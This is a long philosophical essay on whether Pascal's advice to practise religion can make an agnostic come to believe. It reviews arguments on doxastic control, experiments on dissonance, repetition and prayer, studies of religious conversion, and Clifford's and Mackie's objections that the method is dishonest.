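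Joining the parish seems to be a long-range project, since Sally would go to mass week after week, with work and shopping in between, in order to end up believing. Warman and Efird classify Pascal's regimen as long-range control for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be only influence. The entry first distinguishes the two by intention. Someone who visits relatives with different politics may come away with opinions she never meant to acquire, which is influence, whereas long-range control requires aiming at a particular belief. By that test Sally has long-range control. But Alston seems to have counted some deliberate efforts as influence too, and the entry suggests this is because their chance of success may be too low to count as control. Its classic example is Pascal's unbeliever, who can go to mass, take the holy water and still not believe.

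On this understanding, control differs from influence in how reliably it produces the result. A healthy woman who trains sensibly for a marathon can expect to finish it. A lonely man who sensibly moves to a lively city and accepts every invitation may well fall in love, but we wouldn't say he controls whether he does. Warman and Efird argue that the regimen can work but don't estimate how often it does, so "influence" is the safer word until someone knows.

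Influence can be strong without amounting to control, however. Suppose that half the agnostics who join the parish for a year come to believe. Sally could not count on being among them, so she would not control the outcome, but the parish would be a very powerful influence. It could also affect a neighbour who joined only to sing in the choir, because she would hear the same sermons and make the same friends.

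### What it takes to steer a belief

Warman and Efird try to say what Sally would need in order to do more than wait for the parish to affect her. They adapt four conditions from Debus's work on how people regulate their mental lives.

- **Guidance.** She must be able to direct her beliefs towards a goal, in her case belief in God.
- **Intervention.** She must be able to interfere with the processes that form her beliefs.
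- **Manipulation.** She must be able to change the factors that determine her beliefs in a way that makes the desired belief likely. Taking a sedative would interfere with her thinking, but it would not push it in any particular direction.
- **Understanding.** She must know what those factors are and how they work. Practical knowledge is enough, just as people can type a letter without knowing how to program a computer.

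The hardest condition to meet is manipulation, because Sally has to find something she can change. Warman and Efird write that a rational person's evidence and *epistemic standards* determine what she believes. Her epistemic standards are her rules for weighing evidence, including how much she requires before she believes. They argue that a parish could change Sally's standards without changing her evidence.

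To show how, they adapt an example about peanuts. Two colleagues, Ainsley and Hector, are looking at some cookies in a café. They have the same fairly weak evidence that the cookies contain no peanuts. Ainsley wrongly thinks that Hector has a peanut allergy, so he wants much better evidence and withholds judgment. When Hector explains that he has no allergy, a mistake no longer matters much, and Ainsley comes to believe that the cookies are safe, although he has learned nothing new about them.

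Like the worried Ainsley, Sally at first would be mortified to have been fooled about God. She fears growing apart from her friends and family, and becoming a believer might upset her moral views and way of life. Once she joins the parish, her new friends think no less of her for believing. Many of them grew up with these ideas and see little danger in being wrong. If her evidence slightly favours God's existence, she may now find it sufficient.

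Warman and Efird admit that this account is hard to support empirically, and it has another problem. They say a person may lower her standards when failing to believe a truth would be worse for her than believing a falsehood. Pascal has already told Sally that if God exists, she could miss an infinite reward by failing to believe. By their reasoning, her standards should have fallen when she accepted the wager, before she started going to church, but she still didn't believe. Either the infinite stakes did not feel real to her, or the parish changes something besides her estimate of how bad each error would be. It might, for example, make some considerations more vivid and others easier to forget, which is how Garber describes the effect of a new "mind set".

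The condition of understanding causes another problem. To steer herself, Sally must know at the start that the company of believers will tend to make her believe. If she remembers this afterwards, she may wonder whether the parish is the only reason for her faith. Davis describes the nagging thought that one believes only because of "a process of self-hypnosis". He supposes Pascal expected later religious experiences to answer it. The Credamites avoid the problem by forgetting how they came to believe.

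People don't always have to forget why they set out to acquire a belief. Warman and Efird based Sally on a character invented by the philosopher Cook, an aspiring scientist who sets out to replace his creationist outlook with one based on evolutionary biology. He could remember that he began for the sake of his career, but by the end he would know about fossils and genetics, and could say that his reasons for starting no longer mattered. Whether Sally could say the same depends on what she learns in the parish, and becoming less demanding would not count as learning.

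Warman and Efird think it unlikely that anyone could come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 by joining a community that believed it, even if all four conditions were met.

The four conditions that Davis finds in Pascal define the limits more exactly: an undecidable question, a strong wish to believe, an interest in believing, and acting the part. Davis presents the four together as enough for deliberately acquiring a belief. They may not be necessary, because people might also do this in quite different circumstances.

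The conditions exclude cases where the method would obviously fail. The polka-dotted rhinoceros in the gymnasium fails because anyone can go and look. Davis also imagines that the millionaire offers his money for believing that one's life will be a miserable failure, with or without the million. Hardly anyone wants to believe that, so Pascal need not claim that anyone could. An obscure local election fails because the belief would not matter to the person's interests. (Davis later adds that the choice must be unavoidable, but he adds this to defend the method's honesty, not because it would otherwise fail to work.)

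Davis argues briefly that the method works. Experiences partly cause people's beliefs, and people partly control what they experience, so they partly control their beliefs. This is reasonable, but it shows only that people can influence their beliefs, not that a person who meets the four conditions will succeed. Davis himself says that she "probably" will. His student Peter wanted to believe and, as far as Davis knows, remained a sceptic, but his case is not a test of the method because Davis does not say whether he ever tried living as a believer.

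Some cases also seem to meet all four conditions without producing belief. Suppose the millionaire offers Sally the money for believing that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody can find out whether it is, she would love the money, and she knows the belief would get it. She can also act as if she believed it, by saying "even" whenever the subject comes up and teaching it to her nephews. It is hard to imagine that after a year of this she would really think the number was even.

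Unlike the parish, the star case offers Sally no sincere believers, no books arguing for the belief, and no events that could seem to confirm it. If that is why it fails, acting as if one believed is not enough, and the company and apparent evidence do much to produce the belief. Davis partly recognizes this when he adds mixing with believers and reading theologians to taking holy water and attending masses. But he lists them as further ways of acting like a believer, when they may be what makes the acting effective.

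### Self-deception and responsibility

If people can influence their beliefs only slowly and unreliably, it may seem unfair to blame them for what they believe. Odoj sets out the problem as three claims that each look true:

1. Nobody can influence what she believes.
2. Everyone is entitled to act on what she believes.
3. Some people are to blame for what their beliefs led them to do, even when they do not blame themselves.

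These three claims cannot all be true. For example, a landlord might read an old certificate, never check the wiring, and sincerely believe his building is safe. If he has no influence over that belief and may act on it, a fire would not be his fault. Odoj rejects the claim that people have no influence over their beliefs, arguing that they can influence them by deceiving themselves.

In one example, four fathers hear the same news reports that chicken from the shops may be dangerous for small children. Christopher, an ordinary parent, accepts the reports and wants to stop serving chicken. Andrew has a severely autistic son who eats only pasta with chicken, so he wants to check serious sources before taking it away. Thomas, a vegetarian who hates having to cook chicken, accepts the reports immediately. Gregory dislikes cooking and relies on a quick chicken dish, so he calls the reports "probably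 nonsense" and says he will wait for scientific evidence.

Thomas says exactly what Christopher says, and Gregory asks for better evidence just as Andrew does, but they differ in why they ask for as much evidence as they do. Everyone has to balance learning truths against avoiding errors, and Odoj calls the way a person does this her *doxastic strategy*. Odoj thinks practical circumstances may properly affect this strategy. Andrew has more to lose from a mistake, so he is right to be careful. But Thomas and Gregory choose their strategies to reach the conclusions they prefer, and they hide this from themselves, though it would stop working if they saw clearly what they were doing.

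Odoj argues that they are responsible because they could have caught themselves. Adults can think about their own thinking, an ability psychologists call *metacognition*. Thomas could have asked himself whether he would have believed the same reports if they had been about lentils. So freedom over belief, in her view, is the power to notice and correct a bias in one's own judgment, not the power to believe whatever one likes. A young child has little of this power and so bears little responsibility.

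This is much less than direct control, and Alston could have called much of it influence. Still, it applies to Sally in a way that the debate about deciding to believe does not. She joined the parish openly and deceived nobody, including herself. But each week she will hear some argument or testimony and find it more or less convincing, and because she hopes to believe, she may judge a sermon less strictly than she would a newspaper article. She can do this without noticing, as Thomas did. On Odoj's account she would be responsible for it, because she could check for it.

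The check may become less useful over time. Thomas's ordinary standards stayed the same, so he could check his treatment of the chicken reports against them. If Warman and Efird are right about what a parish does, Sally's standards on religious questions will have changed. She could then examine her reasoning carefully, find that it meets her new standards, and honestly conclude that nothing was wrong. She would do better to write down, before she joins, what would convince her.

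### How much control people think they have

Arguments from Holcot to Alston rely on individual philosophers' reports of what they can and cannot do. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have recently surveyed larger numbers of people. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) gave non-philosophers short stories about characters who form beliefs. Most participants agreed that the characters could choose what to believe, and the researchers took this to support voluntarism.

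Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023) found a problem with that conclusion. In their studies, participants tended to call a belief "chosen" even when the character had plainly acquired it indirectly. So people who say that someone chose to believe in God may only mean that she chose to go to church and came to believe there. Pascal and nearly everyone who denies direct control would agree with that.

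*People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports seven studies in which people thought others were more able to change their beliefs voluntarily than they were themselves. This was true whether the others agreed or disagreed with them, and whether they were close to them or strangers. Cusimano and other colleagues found something similar in 2024.

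People know far more about their own evidence than about anyone else's. When Sally considers her own view of God, she is aware of the reasons that keep her from changing it. When she considers her brother's, she sees only the view, so it seems to her that he could drop it if he wanted to. This may mean that people judge their own control more accurately than other people's, in which case the studies give the involuntarists some support. But people could also underestimate their own control, for example by failing to notice how their choice of company and reading has shaped what they find convincing.

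If Sally does come to believe, her old friends may say that she chose to, although she could not have believed just by choosing. Sally may say that she simply came to see the truth, but she might be overlooking her choice of parish. What either of them says about her control is poor evidence of how far the practice changed her mind. It would be more informative to compare people's beliefs before and after they take up a practice with the beliefs of similar people who never do.

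## What experiments and field studies show about practice changing belief

Suppose half the agnostics who join a parish believe in God a year later. Parish life may have changed their minds, or they may already have been moving toward belief when they joined. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to take up a practice and others to do something else. The two groups should then be much alike at the start, so a clear difference in belief afterwards probably comes from the practice.

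The experiments below test parts of what Sally would experience at mass, but none had agnostics attend for a year. She would say things she does not believe, hear the same claims every week, learn to pray, and take instruction among people who were becoming her friends.

### Saying what one does not believe

Sally will recite a creed at mass before she believes it. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger, this should make her uncomfortable, because "I doubt that God exists" conflicts with "I have just told a room full of people that he does." He called this kind of conflict between thoughts *cognitive dissonance*. Sally cannot take back what she said, but she can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe it.

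Festinger expected rewards to weaken this effect. If someone had paid Sally a large sum to recite the creed, the money would explain why she did it, and she would have less to reconcile. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) express the idea as a fraction, D / (D + C). D stands for the thoughts that clash with what a person said, and C for the thoughts that fit with it, including the rewards and threats that led her to say it. A bigger reward increases C, which makes the fraction smaller. They therefore predicted that people would change their opinions most when the reward was just enough to get them to speak.

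They tested this on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of the students $1 and others $20 to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant, a young woman, that the tasks were fun. The woman, who was actually working for the researchers, said a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

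Afterwards, in what looked like a separate survey of the department's experiments, an interviewer asked each student what he had really thought of the tasks. The interviewer did not know who had received what. A control group went to the interview without speaking to the woman. These are the average answers to two of the questions, on scales from −5 to +5:

| | Control group | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
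| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you like to take part in a similar experiment? | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who got $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than either of the other groups did. Their answers to the second question showed the same pattern, but chance could more easily explain those differences.

Like the students who got $20, Pascal's reader has a good reason for what he does, since he goes to mass for the sake of an infinite reward. If Festinger and Carlsmith are right, the wager might make the practice less effective, and someone who drifted into church for no particular reason would be more likely to come to believe. But Pascal's reward is distant and uncertain, so it may not justify reciting the words as well as cash in hand does.

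Festinger and Carlsmith analyzed only 20 students per group. They left out 11 others, who had become suspicious, refused the job, told the woman the truth or, in one case, asked for her phone number to explain later. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group and four in the $20 group. Students who won't mislead a stranger may also be the least likely to talk themselves into liking the pegs, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect. The experimenter also told every student that most people found the tasks interesting, which made it easier for anyone who wanted to think so. And hardly anyone would mind changing their opinion of an hour of dull work.

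### Inferring a belief from one's own behaviour

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation called *self-perception*. He argued that people often infer their own opinions the same way they infer other people's, from behaviour. An onlooker who hears a student praise the tasks for $1 will suppose that he liked them, but if the student got $20, the onlooker will suppose that he wanted the money. Bem thought that the student draws the same conclusion about himself, without feeling any discomfort. When Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to guess a participant's opinion, their guesses followed the same pattern as the real answers.

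After a few months of going to mass every Sunday, Sally might suppose that she must believe some of it, since nobody makes her go. This is a sensible way to learn about herself, but her attendance isn't evidence about God. It could also mislead her about her own beliefs, since she started going because she *didn't* believe.

People might also persuade themselves by thinking up arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith describe two studies by Irving Janis and Bert King in which people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with moved further towards it than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. To check whether the $1 students had simply argued harder, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two raters score them. The $20 students were, if anything, slightly more persuasive, so harder arguing could not explain the result.

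Improvising could still matter in a parish. Reciting a creed is like reading out a prepared speech, whereas Sally would have to find her own words to defend it to a sceptical brother. If Janis and King are right, defending the creed should change her mind more than reciting it. Davis's additions to Pascal's practice, such as public commitment and long conversations with believers, would give her more chances to improvise.

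### The multi-laboratory replication

Later researchers mostly varied people's sense of choice rather than the payment. They asked students to write in favour of a policy they opposed, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply telling others to start. A student who could have refused cannot blame the experimenter for what she wrote, so she should feel more dissonance and change her opinion more. Many studies reported this result.

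Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues had reasons to doubt the induced-compliance effect they tested in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Studies of this kind often had about 20 people per group. The one they chose to repeat, by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper (1983), had ten per group and an effect of 2.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ from one another), while typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.45.

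The new study recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, students first gave their opinion of raising tuition fees in a survey at least a week before the experiment. When they came in, they learned that a university committee was considering a large increase. The researchers randomly assigned them to write arguments for the increase with a reminder that they could refuse, to write the same arguments without the reminder, or to suggest other topics for the university to look into. They had up to five minutes, then rated the increase again from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour).

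| Task | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Opinion afterwards (1–9) | Change since the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the increase, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the increase, no reminder | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggest other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but made no detectable difference to their opinions, so the classic finding about choice did not replicate. Because there were so many participants, even an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

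Arguing for the increase made students about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics. They were still firmly opposed, at about 2.6 on a scale with a midpoint of 5. Students who never argued for the increase also became almost half a point more favourable (last column). Without this comparison group, Vaidis and colleagues would have credited the writing with about twice its real effect.

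Vaidis and colleagues could not establish why writing changed students' opinions. Students who argued for the fee increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, which fits dissonance theory better than Bem's. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favourable, perhaps because the firmest opponents felt worst and changed their minds least. Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort changed people's minds, though they caution that they had not designed the study to test this. Self-persuasion is still a possible explanation, since a student who spends five minutes thinking about what higher fees could pay for may find some of it convincing. She would then have reasons for her new opinion, but only because she had looked for reasons on one side.

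The replication did not directly repeat the 1959 experiment, because it varied choice rather than money. Still, both use the same basic method, and Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reports that studies with too few participants to detect the effect reliably are common throughout dissonance research. Festinger and Carlsmith's result is not reliable enough to support Pascal by itself. The replication's result is more reliable, but the effect is smaller, and it concerns opinions about a university policy, which are partly preferences, whereas Sally would have to change her mind about whether something exists.

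### Hearing the same claims again

Sally will also hear the same doctrines every week. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible factual statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, but not for those that appeared only once. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition also raised people's ratings of statements that contradicted what they knew.

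In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr tested how long repetition makes statements seem truer. More than 500 participants read a set of statements, then rated repeated and new ones immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. They rated the repeated statements as truer every time, but the difference shrank as the interval grew and averaged less than half a point on the rating scale.

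These experiments mostly use trivia, on which people have little at stake and no settled opinion. Sally has heard since childhood that God exists, and if repetition were enough, she would have believed it long ago. Repetition might have more effect on claims she first hears in the parish, such as that a particular line of Isaiah foretold the crucifixion. After ten sermons, that could seem like common knowledge. But a statement seeming slightly more true is a change in credence, and it may be far too small to make her believe.

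At the parish, Sally would also hear the doctrines repeated by people she likes, and would seldom hear the objections. Participants in the trivia experiments see true and false statements in equal numbers, with no source given, so those experiments don't measure how much the parish setting would add to the effect of repetition.

### Learning to hear God

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann did long fieldwork in the Vineyard, a group of evangelical churches in the United States whose members expect God to talk with them when they pray. They imagine going for walks or having coffee with him. Luhrmann recalls in Big Questions Online's *What Happens When We Pray?* that newcomers at first said God did not talk to them. After some months, some reported that they could recognize his voice as they would their mother's on the phone.

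Luhrmann thought that the newcomers had learned a skill. People who pray in this way practise seeing, hearing and even smelling things in their imagination, and she suspected that this practice made what they imagined feel more real. *Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* (Luhrmann and Morgain, 2012) reports a randomized trial of this idea with 104 people, mostly from four churches near San Francisco. Of these, 56 were assigned to imaginative prayer and 48 to lectures about the Gospels. Both groups were to listen to recordings for half an hour a day, six days a week, for four weeks.

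Listeners to the prayer recordings heard a Bible passage and were then invited to imagine themselves in it. In the recording on Psalm 23, they were to see the shepherd's face, feel the breeze, smell the grass and follow him over the hill, with pauses to talk to him. The lectures were a historical introduction to how each Gospel portrays Jesus, and most people who heard them said they enjoyed them.

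After the month, the people in the prayer group described their mental images as more vivid and did better on a task that required using them. They also reported more frequent guidance from God through strong feelings, physical sensations and mental pictures. Luhrmann and Morgain found several signs that prayer had made it more common to see or hear things with no physical source. The people in the lecture group were more likely to say that God had spoken to them through scripture. Almost everyone said they had heard from God, and 79 percent said God had put thoughts into their minds. The two groups did not differ on either measure.

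These outcomes are experiences, and the trial did not test whether prayer leads people to believe in God. It could hardly have done so, because it recruited churchgoers who were "interested in spiritual transformation". Some of the experiences also closely match the instructions in the recordings. Someone who spends 12 hours picturing Jesus will probably report more mental images of him. Interviewers also asked about voices and visions before the month began, which may have encouraged participants to report them. But both groups answered those questions, so the questions alone cannot explain why the groups differed.

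The experiences could still affect belief if people treat them as evidence. Vineyard members learn to pick out thoughts and events that seem to come from God, a skill they call *discernment*. One woman in the trial told the interviewer about a drive through San Francisco with her husband, who worked for a utility company. They took a detour for no particular reason and came across an open electrical box with live wires hanging out, and he knew whom to call. "I don't believe in coincidences," she said, and concluded that God had led them there.

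On the same drive, Sally would probably have thought it a lucky coincidence. After a year of practice she might see it as the woman did, and each such event would then seem to confirm the belief that made her notice it. This complicates Davis's suggestion that later religious experiences could answer the worry that one believes only because of self-hypnosis. If a month of exercises makes such experiences more frequent, having them does not show that the exercises have put a person in touch with God. A believer can reply that God speaks to people who have learned to listen. The trial is consistent with both that reply and the view that imagination alone produced the experiences.

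People of other faiths can train their attention too. Luhrmann and Morgain mention Saba Mahmood's work with pious Muslims in Egypt, who avoid seeing, hearing and talking about things that weaken faith and concentrate on things that strengthen it. Pascal said the will turns the mind towards the aspects of things it likes, and these worshippers direct their attention this way on purpose.

### Religious instruction in the Philippines

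The nearest thing to a test of a whole regimen comes from economics. In *Randomizing religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021) studied an evangelical Protestant programme that taught Christian values and theology to thousands of very poor households in the Philippines. The study was randomized, so they could compare households that received the programme with similar ones that did not. They followed up long after the programme had ended.

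Six months after the programme, households that had received it were more religious than those that had not. After thirty months, the difference in religious intensity had disappeared, but people in the households that had received the programme were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

This is the best evidence here that a course of religious teaching can change people's religion, since chance decided who received it and the change of church lasted at least two and a half years. The programme's effect on belief is less clear. Religiosity covers more than belief, and someone can pray more often without becoming surer that God exists. Most people in the Philippines are Catholic, so becoming Protestant usually meant moving from one form of Christianity to another. Someone who makes that move changes some doctrines but already believes in God, whereas Pascal's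 unbeliever has yet to acquire that belief.

The fading of religious intensity fits Pascal's remark that people need custom to hold on to a belief that keeps slipping away. When the lessons stopped, the households may have lost the habit that kept up their fervour. The change of church may have lasted because a new congregation keeps meeting every week, and leaving it means leaving friends. But Bryan and colleagues studied the programme as a package, so their results do not separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of the company of others.

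The trial also bears on Pascal's promise that the convert will find he has given up nothing. After six months, the households that had received the programme had higher incomes, perhaps because it had increased their grit, but they were no more satisfied with life and ranked themselves lower economically compared with others. By thirty months there was mixed evidence that they were consuming more and ranking themselves higher. On these measures, conversion does not seem to have left people worse off, though it did not make them happier.

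### Who joins and who stays

In her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker traced about a thousand people who had attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. The workshops were run by the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Roughly nine in ten attendees did not join the church, and most of those who joined left within a few years. In the 1970s many people thought that the church brainwashed the young people who came to its workshops. Critics pointed to its members, who had often given up jobs and studies and seemed completely convinced, whereas Barker also counted the attendees who did not join.

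Visitors to the workshops spent days among committed believers, listened to lectures on the doctrine and received a great deal of friendly attention, but most did not join. Even immersion this intense did not reliably make people believe. Barker's figures therefore count against Flew's picture of conversion as brainwashing, at least if brainwashing is supposed to work on most people.

Nobody could have learned what share of workshop visitors joined by visiting the church. Suppose a group holds workshops for 1,000 people a year, and 40 of them join and stay. After ten years it has 400 members, who can all truthfully say that they came to a workshop and now believe. A newcomer will meet these 400 people and none of the 9,600 who went home. She can't tell from the members' sincerity whether the workshop convinces one visitor in 25 or nine in ten, because a community of committed members would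 look much the same in both cases.

Even the correct figure of one in 25 would not show that the workshop had convinced anybody. Before they came, the 40 who stayed may have been lonelier than the rest, more religious or already half persuaded, and some of them might have found a similar faith elsewhere. Such prior differences are called a *selection effect*, which operates when people decide whether to come and again whenever they decide whether to stay.

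People leaving can change a group's average opinion even if nobody changes her mind. In a reading group of ten, for example, five members might have a credence of 0.2 in the view under discussion and five a credence of 0.6, for an average of 0.4. If four of the doubters stop coming, the average among the remaining six is about 0.53. An organizer who surveyed the group at the first and last meetings would see average confidence rise by a third, although no member had become more confident. The same thing can happen when a survey of any course, including one on AI risk, reaches only the people who finish.

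Even careful accounts of how members changed have the same limitation. Rebecca Lester's study of a Mexican convent, as summarized by Luhrmann and Morgain, describes seven stages that new entrants pass through in their first year if they come to see their vocation as rightly chosen. The first is acknowledging a feeling of discomfort as a call from God, and the second is feeling that one belongs in the convent. These stages show how commitment develops in the women who acquire it, but not how often entering a convent produces commitment or whether women who leave go through some of the same stages first.

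One way around self-selection is to study people who did not choose to join. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed dissonance replication, draws on studies of military conscription from outside psychology. The state decides which conscripts serve, so enthusiasm for army life is less likely to explain why they are there. Churches have no equivalent of conscription, but Bryan and colleagues came closest by randomizing who received the teaching.

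### Whether practice "will naturally make you believe"

In the larger studies, the effects on opinion were small, and most of the effects researchers tracked over time faded. The change of churches in the Philippines is the exception.

Sally's year in the parish would last longer than any of these treatments and combine them. She would argue for the doctrines, hear them repeatedly, learn to notice signs of God and make friends who believed. These influences might strengthen one another. For instance, an apparent answer to a prayer would impress her more if her friends also saw it as an answer. Alternatively, most of the effect might come early, with the remaining months adding little. Studies of single influences over short periods cannot show which is the case.

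Pascal's reader also differs from nearly everyone in the studies because he wants to believe. The students had no wish to favour higher fees, and many of the people at Barker's workshops were probably only curious. A strong wish might make practice more effective, as Davis assumes when he includes it among his four conditions. But the churchgoers in Luhrmann's trial started with a faith that Pascal's reader lacks, and so probably did most households in the Philippines.

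Pascal wrote that the practice "will naturally make you believe." If he meant that anyone who follows it can expect to believe, the evidence does not support him, and Barker's figures suggest that even intense immersion usually fails to produce belief. It is more plausible that practice makes belief somewhat more likely and leads some people to a belief they would not otherwise have had. The change of churches in the Philippines supports something close to this, though most of the people involved already believed in God. For an agnostic like Sally, the Stanford Encyclopedia's word "influence" fits better than "control". She could reasonably expect a year of masses to make the doctrines more familiar and perhaps more credible, but she should not count on believing them.

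## Whether it is honest to set out to acquire a belief

Sally would be going to mass hoping it would make her believe. Whether this is honest depends on what she knows when she decides to start. Her eventual belief might be true, or she might learn things at the parish that support it, but she can't appeal to either in advance. For now she has evidence that leaves the question open, an argument that she would benefit from believing, and a method she expects to push her towards one answer.

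### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He had begun to doubt that it was seaworthy, and an overhaul would have been expensive. So he reminded himself how many storms it had survived, trusted in Providence and dismissed his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sailed, he sincerely believed it was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

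Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because he acquired his belief "by stifling his doubts" when he should have investigated. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since his guilt depends on how he got the belief. Clifford's general principle is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

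Most beliefs do not put a shipload of people at risk, so the principle needs more support than this one story. Clifford argues that no belief is entirely private, because each one influences the believer's other beliefs and spreads to her neighbours. He adds that every time she believes something for a bad reason, she weakens her own ability to doubt. He compares her to a thief who makes himself dishonest even if his victim never misses the money and the theft does no other harm.

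Clifford also considers the objection that only the shipowner's action was wrong, since a man can be certain that his ship is sound and still have it inspected. He answers that someone who strongly believes one side of a question, or even wishes to, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. Sally wishes to believe before she enters the church. If she also follows Davis's suggestion that a would-be believer never question the central claims of religion, she will resemble the man Clifford condemns most harshly, who avoids the books and company that might disturb his faith.

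Sally's case is milder than the shipowner's. He had reason to think the ship unsafe and put his passengers at risk, whereas her evidence is balanced and she is mostly risking her own time. But Clifford blames him for having "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his state of mind, and that description fits Sally better, because she would be following a plan, while he seems to have drifted into his conviction one comforting thought at a time.

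The principle may still have exceptions. Clifford condemns unsupported belief largely because of the harm it does, so a large enough benefit might outweigh the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* describes a case in which aliens will destroy humanity unless Clifford himself comes to believe something for which he lacks good evidence. They give him pills that each produce the belief for 24 hours. He would surely do nothing wrong by swallowing one. The philosopher Richard Gale holds that a morally responsible person must have good reasons for each of her beliefs, but even someone who agrees with him might think this duty less important than saving humanity.

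The pills show that a person can be justified in giving herself a belief she has no evidence for, but they are a poor guide to Sally's plan. Clifford knows what the aliens will do, whereas Sally does not know whether anyone is offering the reward. Each pill also wears off in a day, while Sally hopes that the effect will be permanent.

### Mackie's charge

In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), the philosopher J. L. Mackie accuses Pascal more directly, arguing that his advice amounts to recommending self-deception. Feser (2025) explains that Mackie therefore denies Pascal's claim that reason requires wagering for God. Mackie accepts that the method can work, but in a passage that Davis quotes, he describes it as "playing tricks on oneself" and says that it does "violence to one's reason and understanding." He adds that if the odds are heavily against God's existence, a person who cultivates the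 belief rejects every rational principle for dealing with uncertainty.

Davis replies that Mackie has misread Pascal. He takes Mackie to be objecting to very improbable beliefs, such as the belief that it will not rain in Los Angeles next winter. But Pascal's advice concerns a question that reason cannot settle, and he does not say the odds are against God.

This reply addresses Mackie's remark about odds but not his remark about tricks, which concerns how the belief arises. If a hypnotist made Sally believe in God, he would bypass her reason even if her evidence were perfectly balanced. The reply also doesn't defend people who use the wager as a last resort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the wager to a trump card that a theist could play even against a compelling argument for atheism. A theist who used the wager this way, and went to mass to make himself believe, would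 be doing what Mackie describes.

Davis recognizes that a critic could set aside the odds and object that it is wrong to believe anything for practical reasons alone. He imagines a millionaire offering him a million dollars to believe that it will rain in Los Angeles on 25 April 2031. The critic would tell him to suspend judgment until there is conclusive evidence. Davis expects people to disagree about this case, but he thinks he can defend Pascal without settling it, because Pascal's reader cannot suspend judgment in any way that makes a difference.

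### Whether the choice is forced

This defence relies on an idea from the American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896). A choice is *forced* if there is no third alternative. Someone asked to call a theory either true or false can avoid the choice by saying nothing, but someone asked to accept a truth or go without it cannot, because she goes without it for as long as she delays.

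Davis takes Pascal's "you must wager" to mean that the choice whether to believe in God is forced, because an agnostic who never makes up her mind misses whatever she would have gained by believing, just as an atheist does. Davis then argues that nobody has a duty to do what is logically or pragmatically impossible for her. Since suspending judgment is "pragmatically impossible", Sally has no duty to do it, and she is within her intellectual rights to take steps to make herself believe.

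"Impossible" is too strong, since Davis admits that Sally is psychologically able to stay undecided. She just can't collect the reward if she does. Suppose someone offers a juror $10,000 if she is convinced of the defendant's guilt by Friday, and nothing if she thinks him innocent or can't decide. Staying undecided would cost her as much as believing him innocent, but she could still do it, and she should if the testimony were evenly balanced.

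The million-dollar offer is forced in the same sense, because anyone who suspends judgment about the rain loses the money, just as someone who expects a dry day does. If Davis's defence permits Sally to make herself believe in God, it also permits him to make himself believe it will rain. He therefore can't leave the million-dollar case undecided, as he hoped to.

A choice can also force someone to act without forcing her to believe anything. A dying patient may have to decide tonight whether to take an untested drug, because if she puts off the decision she goes without it. But she can take the drug while thinking it has one chance in ten of working. Even Clifford would approve. He says people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because they may get the evidence they need by acting and observing the results.

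The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a religious version of this to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. He thought people may hope for life after death, as long as it is possible for all they know and the hope makes them happier or more useful. He did not think this entitled them to believe in it. Sally could go to mass under the same conditions, hoping that God exists and living accordingly.

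Whether hope is enough depends on what God rewards. If he rewards people for seeking him, Sally can place her bet without trying to change her beliefs. But Jones describes the Christian bargain as immortality in return for believing, and on those terms going to mass in hope would not earn the reward. Sally would then have to choose between trying to believe and giving up her chance of immortality. That choice is forced, but so is the juror's choice whether to start talking herself into the defendant's guilt, and nobody would say that being forced to choose makes it honest for the juror to do so.

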